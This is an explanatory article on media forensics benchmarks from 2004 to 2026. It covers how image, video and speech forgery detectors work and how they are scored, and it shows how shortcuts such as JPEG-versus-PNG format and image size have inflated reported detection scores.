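# What two decades of media forensics benchmarks show about overstated progress in detection

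## How forgery detectors work and how they are scored

Media forensics is the study of how to tell authentic images, video and sound recordings from edited or synthetic ones. Its main tool is the detector, a program that gives a media file a score for how likely it is to be forged or synthetic. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of real and fake files with a scoring rule. Since the Columbia dataset of 2004, one benchmark after another has become saturated, meaning that the best detectors score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. The same detectors have often done much worse on files from outside the benchmark.

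Most forgery detection is passive, meaning that the analyst has only the file. A camera could instead embed a watermark when it records, but Farid points out in *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection* that this protects only pictures from specially equipped cameras.

### What counts as a forgery

The oldest forgeries alter only part of an image. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) lists three common ones: splicing, which pastes in a region from another picture; copy-move, which duplicates a region of the same picture; and inpainting, which hides an object by extending the background over it. In video, a face swap puts one person's face on another person's body, and related methods transfer an actor's expressions to someone else. Some effective fakes need no AI. A 2019 video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk or confused just by slowing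 down the footage.

Fake speech comes from text-to-speech systems, which read out any text in the target's voice, and voice conversion systems, which make a recording of one speaker sound like another. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge that includes both. Generators can also produce a whole picture, clip or recording from scratch, often from a written prompt. No part of such a file is authentic, whereas most of the pixels in a splice usually are.

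### Camera traces

A photograph carries traces of the camera that took it. The lens bends colours by slightly different amounts, so the red, green and blue layers do not quite line up. A mosaic of colour filters behind the lens lets each sensor element record only one colour. The camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a faint periodic pattern. The sensor also adds a noise pattern, because manufacturing flaws make some elements slightly more sensitive than others. This noise pattern stays much the same from one photo to the next but differs between individual cameras.

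A region from another camera interrupts these patterns. An analyst who can measure them may therefore find a splice that the eye cannot.

### JPEG compression, once and twice

Compression leaves traces too, and most research on them concerns JPEG, which *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) calls the most widely used compression format. A JPEG encoder first separates brightness from colour and cuts the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It then uses a frequency transform, the discrete cosine transform, to convert each block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern of light and dark, from a flat tone to a fine check.

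The main loss comes next. The encoder divides each coefficient *u* by a whole number *q*, the step, and rounds the result:

v = round(u / q)

The file stores *v* and the table of steps. Software that opens the file multiplies *v* by the step *q*, but this cannot recover what the rounding removed. With a step of 7, a coefficient of 38 is stored as 5 and returns as 35. The steps in the table depend on the quality factor, a number the user picks when saving. A lower quality factor means larger steps, coarser rounding and a smaller file.

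Editing a JPEG and saving it again compresses it a second time. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photo saved at quality 70 and then at quality 90. For one of the low frequencies, the step is 7 in the first save and 2 in the second. After the first save, every coefficient at that frequency is a multiple of 7. The second save divides those multiples by 2, which gives 0, 3.5, 7, 10.5, 14 and so on. Values of 3.5 end up as either 3 or 4, but nothing lands on 1, 2, 5 or 6. A histogram of how often each stored value occurs across the picture's blocks therefore has gaps, whereas the histogram for a photo saved once would decline smoothly away from zero.

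When the second step is larger than the first, as with steps of 2 and then 3, the histogram has peaks instead.

| Steps | Values after the first save | Stored after the second save | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, then 2 | 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 | 0, 3 or 4, 7, 10 or 11, 14 | gaps at 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13 |
| 2, then 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | peaks at 1 and 3, which each collect two values |

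The pattern repeats every *q*₁ / gcd(*q*₁, *q*₂) bins, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. This works out to every seven bins in the first row and every two in the second. Software varies in how it rounds, so real histograms are messier.

Double compression can also show where a forgery is. The background of a spliced photo has gone through both saves, so its histogram has the gaps. The pasted region usually lacks them, because its histogram looks like that of a single save unless its old 8×8 grid lines up with the new one, which happens in only one of 64 possible positions. However, Farid notes that double compression does not prove malice, since a person can save a photo again after merely viewing it. Berthet and Dugelay observe in *AI-Based Compression* that the histogram shows no anomaly if both saves use the same quality factor.

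### Generator traces

Many image generators work on a small internal grid of numbers, which a component called the decoder enlarges into a full picture. This enlargement, or upsampling, repeats the same arithmetic at fixed intervals and can leave a faint regular pattern. A Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different frequencies, shows the pattern as isolated peaks. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pattern typically repeats every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) had already found stable patterns specific to individual generative adversarial networks, an early family of image generators, and compared these "fingerprints" to the noise pattern of a camera sensor.

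A generator's decoder leaves a trace even when it only reconstructs a real photograph. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator, and the artefact still appeared. Compression traces can therefore be hard to tell apart from generator traces. JPEG AI, a new standard, compresses pictures with a neural network, and *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) showed that detectors tend to class real photographs in that format as synthetic.

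### Learned detectors

The classical tools measure a trace that a researcher chose in advance, while a learned detector uses whatever features separate the labels in its training data.

*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) describes a simple detector that uses a large general-purpose image model without changing it. The model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Training on 162,000 fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many real pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, adjusts the weights until fakes tend to score high and real pictures low. The user then picks a threshold, and the program flags every file that scores above it.

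Nobody tells the detector which trace to use, and researchers can guess wrong about which one it uses. Many thought the Fourier peaks were an important cue. Mandelli and colleagues removed the peaks from synthetic images and retested the five deep-learning detectors that had done well enough before. Only one lost a large share of its detections, around half on average. A crude program that measured only the peaks lost about 83%.

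Cozzolino and colleagues added noise to real photographs and then removed it using a diffusion model, a generator that makes pictures by removing noise step by step. The copies showed the same content as the originals, yet the detector's score moved further towards "fake" the more they were reprocessed, so the cue was not a visible mistake in the scene. According to their analysis, the cue lies mainly in the low and middle frequencies, not in the fine detail where earlier work had concentrated.

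### Scoring ten files

Take five fakes and five real files, with these scores from an imaginary detector:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Real | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags four fakes (true positives, TP) and one real file (a false positive, FP). It passes four real files (true negatives, TN) and misses one fake (a false negative, FN). Accuracy is the share of all files that it gets right:

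accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 8/10 = 0.8

The false positive rate is the share of real files that it wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of fakes that it passes:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 1/5 = 0.2

miss rate = FN / (FN + TP) = 1/5 = 0.2

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and accuracy may not register the change at all:

| Threshold | Fakes caught | Real files flagged | Accuracy | False positive rate | Miss rate |
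|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.28 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

A newspaper that especially wants to avoid calling a real photograph fake would choose the top row, while a platform that sends every flagged file to a human reviewer might prefer the bottom row.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of files. The main evaluation set of ASVspoof 5 holds 542,086 fake recordings and 138,688 genuine ones, so a program that called everything fake would be right 80% of the time, with a false positive rate of 100%. For unbalanced sets like this, *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) recommends the equal error rate (EER) over accuracy. The EER is the error rate at the threshold *t* where the two kinds of error are equally frequent:

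EER = false positive rate(t) = miss rate(t)

In the example that happens at 0.5, and the EER is 0.2. (Speech researchers often name the errors the other way round, so that a "miss" is a genuine recording that the system rejects. The EER comes out the same.)

The AUC, short for area under the curve, does without a threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real file:

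AUC = pairs in which the fake scores higher / all pairs of one fake and one real file

AUC is the share of fake-real pairs in which the fake scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Five fakes and five real files make 25 pairs. The fake at 0.65 scores below the real file at 0.70, and the fake at 0.30 scores below the real files at 0.70 and 0.40. The fake scores higher in the other 22 pairs, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

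Neither the AUC nor the EER measures whether anyone could have picked a good threshold beforehand. Suppose the next batch of files came from a different phone and every score rose by 0.22. The ranking would not change, so the AUC would still be 0.88 and the EER 0.2. But a user who kept the threshold at 0.5 would now get the results in the bottom row of the table, flagging two real files in five. Wang and colleagues replaced the EER as their main measure with a weighted sum of the two error rates, which they report both at the best threshold in hindsight and at one fixed in advance. Even with a fixed threshold and known error rates, the proportion of flagged files that are really fake also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the files in use.

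### What the test files share with the training files

The same formula can give very different scores for the same detector, depending on where the test files come from. Cozzolino and colleagues, for example, trained a probe on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ImageNet. A same-dataset test would set aside some of those images before training and score the probe on them. A cross-dataset test uses images from a separate collection. For theirs, the team took real photos from RAISE, a different photo archive, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes that other researchers had gathered. A cross-generator test uses fakes from generators absent from the training data. The team tested the probe on nine such generators, and these tests changed both the generator and the dataset.

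When the detector was built on one of the smaller image models, its AUC was 0.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.98 on DALL-E 3 and 0.64 on Adobe's Firefly. Images from an unfamiliar generator are evidently not always harder to detect. The detector did far better when built on the largest model, with an average AUC of 0.99 and a low of 0.92, again on Firefly.

A test can also change the generator without changing the dataset. ASVspoof 5 takes its genuine speech from one large corpus, but no speaker or method of faking appears in both the training and the evaluation data. Changing only the dataset can also make a detector fail. Korus (2018), in *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes*, trained a network to recognise double compression on photos from the same four cameras as the test photos. When the network was trained on another collection instead,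 training seemed to go normally, but the results on the test photos were nearly random.

A detector's score can misrepresent its ability to detect forgeries if it relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with forgery. The detector will score well on other datasets where the cue still predicts the label and fail on those where it does not.

Leakage is information shared between training and test data that would not be available when the detector is used in practice. It raises the test score without making the detector better on files that lack this connection to its training data.

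A detector's AUC can rise from 0.88 to 0.99 because it measures the traces of forgery more precisely, or because it has found a shortcut or benefited from leakage. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

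## Benchmarks from 2004 to 2026 and the rise of their scores

Media forensics benchmarks have changed in response to new kinds of forgery. The earliest contained photographs with pasted regions, and later ones added synthetic voices, face swaps, and fully generated images and videos. Much the same cycle has repeated for 22 years. Detectors score near the maximum on a dataset but fail on other files, and someone then builds a harder dataset.

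### The Columbia blocks

The *Columbia Image Splicing Detection Evaluation Dataset*, released in 2004, contains 933 authentic and 912 spliced image blocks, each 128 pixels square. The blocks come from 322 pictures, 312 of them from CalPhotos, an online collection of natural history photographs. Columbia University researchers took the other ten with a Canon camera.

To make most of the spliced blocks, the team traced an object in Photoshop, pasted it into a picture without smoothing the edges, and cropped out a block that included part of the boundary. They made the other 180 from authentic blocks of uniform texture or tone, copying a strip 20 pixels wide and pasting it elsewhere in the same block to imitate a forger covering the hole left by a deleted object. Most researchers would now call this copy-move forgery.

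The task was easier than most real cases because a detector did not have to search a whole photograph for the forgery, and the pasted objects kept hard edges that a careful forger would blend. According to the file list, all 127 blocks from the team's own Canon pictures are authentic. A detector could have correctly classified about one in seven authentic blocks by recognising the camera, although there is no evidence that any did.

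The documentation calls the dataset "a preliminary effort". The team assumed that the CalPhotos pictures were unedited but had not confirmed this with the people who supplied them, so some of the "authentic" labels may be wrong.

Ng, Chang and colleagues (2005) soon warned in *Columbia Photographic Images and Photorealistic Computer Graphics Dataset* that a technique's results may differ greatly from one dataset to another because each can have its own bias. In their example, a classifier trained on a collection whose photographs mainly show buildings and whose computer graphics mainly show forests might learn to tell buildings from forests.

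### CASIA and the 2021 replication

The Chinese Academy of Sciences released the next widely used benchmark, CASIA, in two versions between 2009 and 2013. Version 1 has 800 authentic and 921 tampered images, and version 2 has 7,491 authentic and 5,123 tampered images. Published scores on version 2 were soon close to 100%. Kaur and Gupta reported an accuracy of 97.3% in 2016, and Islam and colleagues reported 99.9% in 2020.

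*Analysing Statistical methods for Automatic Detection of Image Forgery* (2021) tested those two methods and three others on a much wider range of images. All five are classical methods that use hand-picked ("hand-crafted") features, such as local textures or the frequency coefficients of JPEG blocks. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, learns from these features to separate authentic images from tampered ones. The team found no source code for any of the five, so they rewrote them from their published descriptions.

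On CASIA, the rewritten methods scored between 94% and 97%, within five points of the published figures. The team then trained and tested them on other collections, one at a time. On COVERAGE, which has 100 authentic and 100 copy-move images, all five scored 47.5% or lower, below the 50% expected from guessing. The small number of images does not explain this, because the same methods scored between 85% and 93% on MICC-F220, a copy-move set of about the same size.

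The scores fell further when the training and test images came from different collections. After training on CASIA version 1, the methods scored between 42% and 66% on two MICC sets, COVERAGE and a set of colour splices that Columbia released in 2006. Across these four sets and CASIA version 2, their accuracy was on average about 41 points lower than on version 1.

One result recurs in these tests. The team ran 25 cross-dataset tests on CASIA version 2, and 11 of them gave an accuracy between 60.6% and 60.8%. This looks better than chance, but most of the images in that dataset are authentic:

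7,491 / (7,491 + 5,123) = 0.594

A program that answered "authentic" every time would therefore be right about 59% of the time on the full dataset, and slightly more often on a test sample with a few more authentic images. The team's second measure, macro-F1, supports this explanation. The F1 score of a class combines precision (how many of the files given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of the files that deserve the label get it), and macro-F1 averages the scores of the two classes. If 60.7% of the test images are authentic, always answering "authentic" gives:

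F1 for authentic = 2 × 0.607 × 1 / (0.607 + 1) = 0.755

F1 for tampered = 0

macro-F1 = (0.755 + 0) / 2 = 0.38

The program's macro-F1 was 0.38 or 0.39 on all 11 tests. For five of them, the team noted that the program never identified one of the two classes.

Some results were well below chance. Kaur and Gupta's method, trained on the Columbia colour splices, scored 31.2% on CASIA version 2, so reversing all its answers would have given 68.8%. It had evidently learned a cue whose relationship to splicing was reversed in the new images.

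A few methods did transfer. Two trained on CASIA version 1 scored between 79% and 80% on version 2, but both versions come from the same institution and may share properties that other collections lack. On manipulated pictures from the web, the best result for any method and training set was 74.4%. Training on a mixture of web pictures did not help much, since the methods then scored between 53% and 64% on other pictures from the same mixture.

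In the replication, two of the rewritten methods scored far below their published results on the Columbia colour splices. One reached 80.0% rather than the published 97.8%, and the other 72.6% rather than 98.2%. The team treated the close match on CASIA as evidence that the code was right, but a mistake or an unpublished step could also explain the gap on Columbia. Either way, the same code did very well on CASIA and badly on most other collections.

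### From edited photographs to generated video

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its media forensics evaluations in 2017. One of its 2018 development sets has 997 authentic and 5,711 spliced images. The five rewritten methods scored between 84% and 91% when trained and tested on a balanced sample of that set.

Speech researchers started their own series, ASVspoof, in 2015 out of concern that fake speech could fool systems that identify people by voice. The organisers have since released several new editions. The 2019 test of synthetic and converted speech has 7,355 genuine and 63,882 fake recordings. The best single system in that edition had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.04%, according to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

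FaceForensics++ (2019) made face video the main material for testing detectors. It has 1,000 real videos and now 5,000 manipulated ones made with five methods. *Lightweight Complementary-Cue Fusion for Robust Video Face Forgery Detection* (2026) compares 11 detectors trained on it, and ten of them have AUCs between 0.97 and 0.98 on the FaceForensics++ test videos. The same ten score between 0.67 and 0.75 on Celeb-DF v2, a 2020 collection of celebrity face swaps, and between 0.67 and 0.72 on the dataset from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), also from 2020.

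The detector in *Unveiling Deepfakes* (2026) raised the previous best AUC on FaceForensics++ from 0.987 to 0.990, and little room for improvement remains. On DFDC, it beat every other method in the comparison with an AUC of only 0.735. *DBCF* (2026) attributes the difficulty of DFDC to its greater variety of people, backgrounds, recording conditions and manipulation methods, which may hide subtle traces of forgery.

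Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also sought variety in *Celeb-DF++*, arguing that most existing datasets, however large, covered too few kinds of forgery to produce detectors that work on new kinds. They extended Celeb-DF to 22 forgery methods in three groups: face swaps, transferred expressions and "talking faces", in which software animates a face to match speech.

Other benchmarks used fully synthetic images. GenImage (2023) has millions of images and covers eight generators. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report an AUC of 0.9999 on it for their company's detector, but they also mention a later analysis that found that differences in compression and image size distorted the benchmark's results. Deepfake-Eval-2024 uses fakes that people shared online in 2024. The best commercial detector in its original tests had an AUC of 0.90 on images and 0.79 on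 video.

AIGVDBench, released in January 2026, is roughly the video counterpart of GenImage. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected more than 440,000 videos, with fakes from 20 open-source and 11 closed-source generators. They converted every video to the same compression format so that detectors could not use format differences to tell real from fake. By default, detectors train on fakes from one generator, Open-Sora, so the average score mostly measures performance on generators not seen in training. However, the newest generators included date from March 2025. The team left out Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 because of regional access restrictions and the work involved.

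The table gives accuracy for the first three benchmarks, EER (lower is better) for ASVspoof, and AUC for the rest. The early and late scores in a row often come from different test procedures. A dash means there is no comparable score.

| Benchmark | Year | Contents | Early best score | Late best score | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 2004 | 933 authentic and 912 spliced image blocks | 75.9% (2016) | 85.6% (2020) | Columbia colour splices, CASIA |
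| CASIA version 2 | 2009–2013 | 7,491 authentic and 5,123 tampered images | 97.3% (2016) | 99.9% (2020) | NIST evaluations |
| NIST | from 2017 | 997 authentic and 5,711 spliced images in one 2018 set | 91.1% (2021) | – | Later NIST editions |
| ASVspoof | from 2015 | 7,355 genuine and 63,882 fake recordings in the 2019 test | 4.04% (2019, single system) | – | ASVspoof 5 (2024) |
| FaceForensics++ | 2019 | 1,000 real and 5,000 manipulated face videos | 0.987 (before April 2026) | 0.990 (April 2026) | Celeb-DF, DFDC |
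| DFDC | 2020 | Face-swap videos with varied people and settings | 0.719 (2023, trained elsewhere) | 0.947 (2026, trained elsewhere) | Celeb-DF++ |
| GenImage | 2023 | Millions of images, eight generators | – | 0.9999 (2026) | AI-GenBench, with 36 generators |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 2024 | Fakes shared online in 2024 | 0.90 images, 0.79 video | 0.915 images, 0.822 video (2026) | DF26, for video |
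| Celeb-DF++ | 2025 | 53,196 fake face videos, 22 methods | 0.830 (2025) | 0.943 (2026) | DF26 |
| AIGVDBench | 2026 | Over 440,000 videos, 31 generators | 0.918 open-source, 0.941 closed-source (January) | 0.980 open-source, 0.958 closed-source (by November) | DF26, RA-Bench |

The Columbia scores are the published ones. The same two methods scored 74.4% and 75.6% in the replication, so researchers moved away from the blocks before either method had come close to classifying them all correctly.

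### Scores in late 2026

CASIA, FaceForensics++ and GenImage are saturated, though FaceForensics++ is saturated only for detectors that train on it. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Real Distribution Bias Correction* (2026) describes its own result on FaceForensics++ as near-saturated. Miyachi and Uys tested an image detector that had a nearly perfect score on GenImage but had not trained on FaceForensics++. Its AUC on FaceForensics++ frames was only 0.811, so its GenImage score evidently did not mean that it could recognise older face swaps.

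DFDC is still difficult for detectors trained on other datasets, but their scores have risen. The 2023 detector UCF had an AUC of 0.719, and the *Bias Correction* detector reached 0.827 in March 2026. Miyachi and Uys report 0.947 for a detector specialised in videos of people. They tested their own company's product on about 1,000 clips, after removing any that closely resembled its training data. That training data came from a competition that continually adds new fakes, whereas most of the other detectors trained only on FaceForensics++. At least some of the improvement on DFDC is probably real, since these detectors did not train on it.

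Comparisons between papers can mislead even when the detector and benchmark are the same. Effort, a leading detector from 2025, has three different AUCs on Celeb-DF++. Pagon and colleagues cite 0.830, from single frames after training on Celeb-DF. Miyachi and Uys cite 0.851, from whole videos. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.787, also from whole videos, with a version trained on FaceForensics++. The rise from 0.830 to 0.943 in the table is larger than these differences, but those two scores also come from different procedures.

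Scores on AIGVDBench are approaching the maximum fastest. When it appeared in January, the best average AUCs Ma and colleagues reported were 0.918 on open-source generators and 0.941 on closed-source ones. By September, Cao, Chu and colleagues (2026) had reached 0.980 and 0.951 in *TRACE*. They reported leads of 12.87% and 17.01% over the strongest competing detectors, but they had retrained those detectors themselves, and the retrained versions did worse than the best January results. Compared with the January results, the AUC gains are 0.061 and 0.011.

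Pagon and colleagues came close to the January scores with a linear probe trained on the features of a general-purpose video model. Its average AUC across all 31 generators was 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. A similar probe had an EER of 4.78% on the 2019 ASVspoof test. They conclude that such benchmarks largely measure a general understanding of video or speech, and that a specialised detector that barely beats the probe has not shown any forensic understanding. The first conclusion may go too far. The probe that Cozzolino and colleagues trained on a general image model did respond to a trace of the generator, so a simple probe's success does not prove that its cue is unrelated to forgery.

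A high AUC on AIGVDBench can also hide a lot of missed fakes. *VICA* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.947 on the open-source generators for its detection-only version. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real videos, its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real videos passed, is 85.25%. Since 95% of real videos pass, the share of fakes caught must be:

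2 × 85.25% − 95% = 75.5%

The detector therefore misses about one fake in four, so the benchmark can still separate methods at strict thresholds.

Two newer datasets have already restarted the cycle. DF26, released in September 2026, has 271 real videos of people speaking in public and 2,420 fakes from seven recent generators. To keep the content similar, Shykula and colleagues had a model describe each real video and used the description to generate its fake counterparts. They also gave every clip the same length, resolution and compression format. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% of those in Celeb-DF++.

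Shykula and colleagues then tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.943 on Celeb-DF++, but only from 0.440 to 0.697 on DF26. The detector that scored best on Celeb-DF++ fell to 0.498 on DF26, which is no better than guessing. The test was severe because the detectors had learned from altered faces, while DF26 contains entirely generated scenes. A detector built for generated video did better on DF26, but still scored lower there than on AIGVDBench. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) gives its AUCs as 0.939 and 0.958 on the two parts of AIGVDBench and 0.785 on DF26.

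The other dataset, RA-Bench, consists of generated videos of crisis events. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on it, including six that also have scores on AIGVDBench. The detectors' average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real videos, they caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, compared with 5% for random flagging.

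## Compression, image size and silence as accidental labels

Suppose a program calls an image fake if its file format is lossless, like PNG, which stores every pixel exactly. On 100 JPEG photographs and 100 generated PNGs, it gets all 200 right and has an AUC of 1. If someone converts the fakes to JPEG, the program calls all 200 images real. Its accuracy falls to 50%, and its AUC falls to 0.5 because all the scores are tied. If the photographs were PNGs and the fakes JPEGs, the program would get every image wrong.

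A learned detector can end up separating real files from fake ones by traces of their file format. The people who build a benchmark usually get the real and fake files by different routes. The photographs might come from a web archive, where nearly everything is a JPEG, while the fakes come straight from a generator. Each route leaves marks on the files, and the detector can learn any mark that separates the two labels. It doesn't need to know the file format, because JPEG's rounding changes the pixels themselves, and those changes remain if someone later saves the picture as a PNG.

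Researchers have produced this effect on purpose. *Beyond Silence* (2024) describes an experiment in which an earlier team applied MP3 compression to only the genuine recordings in a speech dataset, for both training and testing. The EER was 0%. When the team instead compressed only the fakes in the test data, the EER rose above 99%, because the detector had learned to treat MP3 compression as a sign of genuine speech.

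Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, offer a formal definition. Let S be the label and Z the traces that are inherent to a method of synthesis. Let C be the marks left by incidental choices, such as how much silence a system puts at the start of a file. A detector depends on a shortcut if two conditions hold:

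1. C and S are statistically associated in the training data.
2. The detector's internal features carry information about C beyond what Z already provides.

Compression, image size or silence can act as an accidental label if it differs between a benchmark's real and fake files and the detector relies on that difference. Researchers can check for the difference by measuring the files. To check whether the detector relies on it, they have to change that property, leave the traces of manipulation intact and see whether the detector's performance drops. This is difficult with compression, because compressing a file may also damage those traces.

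### Compression artefacts in CASIA

Cattaneo, Roscigno and Ferraro Petrillo (2014) found evidence of such marks in CASIA, the collection of tampered photographs. Their paper, *Experimental Evaluation of an Algorithm for the Detection of Tampered JPEG Images*, tested a well-known algorithm published by Lin and colleagues in 2009, which looks for the effects of double compression in a JPEG's frequency coefficients. The algorithm did very well on CASIA, but the team then noticed an anomaly in many of the images. They wrote a variant that used the anomaly, and it scored even higher.

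Later that year, Cattaneo and Roscigno (2014), in *A Possible Pitfall in the Experimental Analysis of Tampering Detection Algorithms*, built a replacement dataset that avoided the artefacts by spreading properties such as the JPEG quality factor evenly across its images. Lin's algorithm did worse on it. In *Improving the experimental analysis of tampered image detection algorithms for biometric systems*, the full team of Cattaneo, Roscigno and Ferraro Petrillo (2018) tested several variants of the algorithm tuned to the artefacts. These beat the original on CASIA, but the performance of all of them "radically decreased" on the new images.

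The variants are the stronger part of this evidence, because they improved by using a quirk of the dataset, so the quirk must have helped to predict the label. The fall on the new dataset is harder to interpret, because the new images also differed from CASIA in other ways. Double compression is easier to detect with some pairs of quality factors than with others, so an even spread of pairs may have made the task harder even for a method that was working as intended.

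The studies also tested only one algorithm and its variants, so they do not show that other methods with high scores on CASIA used the same artefacts, although the dataset would have allowed it. Researchers kept using CASIA despite these findings.

### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in GenImage

GenImage has a simpler version of the problem. Its photographs come from ImageNet and are JPEGs, most with a quality factor of 96, while its fakes are all PNGs. The one-rule program would therefore have an AUC of 1 on the original files, slightly better than the 0.9999 that Miyachi and Uys report for their commercial detector. Their detector may not use the file format at all, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

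The same imbalance is common in other datasets. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compares six datasets of generated images, including GenImage. In all six, the fakes were PNGs, while all or most of the photographs had started as JPEGs. One dataset's builders had re-saved the photographs as PNGs, which matches the formats but does not undo the earlier compression.

To find out whether detectors used this difference, the team trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on one GenImage generator at a time. They then compressed the test images. At a quality factor of 95, which is light compression, the average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators was only 53.91%. The detectors flagged almost no photographs by mistake, so they must have caught only about 8% of the fakes:

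2 × 53.91% − 100% = 7.8%

This result could mean that the detectors learned to treat compressed images as real, or that they learned genuine traces of the generators, which the compression then erased.

To separate the two, Grommelt and colleagues took real face photographs from FFHQ, a collection stored as PNGs, and compressed them by increasing amounts. They then gave them to the detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney.

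| Format | PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs correctly classed as real | 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

The lightest compression cut the share of real photographs that the detector wrongly flagged from 19.55% to 5.16%. Real photographs contain no generator traces for compression to erase, so if the detector had responded only to such traces, its answers should have changed little. Compression itself evidently made the detector more likely to label a photograph "real".

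The control leaves some doubt, because fine detail in an uncompressed photograph could resemble a generator's trace, and compression would remove that detail too. The detector must have combined compression with other cues, since it passed four out of five PNG photographs, while the one-rule program would have called them all fake.

Retraining gave more direct evidence. The team kept only the training photographs with a quality factor of 96 and compressed an equal number of fakes at the same setting. Compression could then no longer tell the detector which images were real. The new detectors coped better with compressed test images:

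| Quality of test images | Trained on original GenImage | Trained with all images at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

Before retraining, a detector trained on BigGAN, an older generator, classed every image as real at quality 95. After retraining, its results hardly changed until the quality fell to 60. The averages at quality 60 are still close to guessing, probably because strong compression erases real traces too.

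### Image size

Each of GenImage's eight generators produces square images of one fixed size, whereas the dataset's photographs vary in size and shape, with many around 450 pixels on each side. ResNet50 resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before analysing it. A typical photograph shrinks to about half its width, while a 256-pixel fake shrinks by only an eighth and a 128-pixel fake is enlarged. Resizing leaves marks that depend on the scale, so a detector can infer a picture's original size from them.

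Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors relied on image size by running them on ImageNet photographs of many sizes. A detector that partly relied on size should make most of its mistakes on photographs the same size as the fakes in its training data. They used the detectors retrained at quality 96, because the original ones recognised almost every photograph by its compression.

| Training fakes | Size in pixels | Scale factor to 224 pixels | Photographs most often called fake |
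|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 × 128 | 1.75 | Very small, with one side of 100 to 150 pixels |
| ADM | 256 × 256 | 0.88 | Around the size of the fakes or slightly larger |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 0.44 | No clear pattern |
| Midjourney | 1024 × 1024 | 0.22 | Large |

The pattern fits the prediction, although some size ranges contained very few photographs. Stable Diffusion is an expected exception because its fakes are about as large as most of the photographs, which makes size a poor clue to the label.

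The team then trained detectors without either cue. They could do this only for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, the three generators with 512-pixel output, because ImageNet has too few photographs close to the other generators' output sizes. They selected photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side, all with a quality factor of 96, and matched the subjects of the real and fake pictures. This reduced the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

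The new detectors were trained on less than a quarter of the data but were much more accurate across the eight generators. Average accuracy rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, an image classifier with a different design. For one pair of training and test generators, ResNet50's accuracy rose by 41.29 points.

The size shortcut had made GenImage's original cross-generator results too low for some pairs of generators and too high for others. A detector that has learned to associate 512-pixel images with fakery can't use that cue when the fakes are 128 or 1,024 pixels wide, and their size may even make it more likely to classify them as real. Between generators with the same output size, the shortcut raised scores. Accuracy on Wukong for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion fell by about seven points after the correction, so part of their earlier success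 had come from size.

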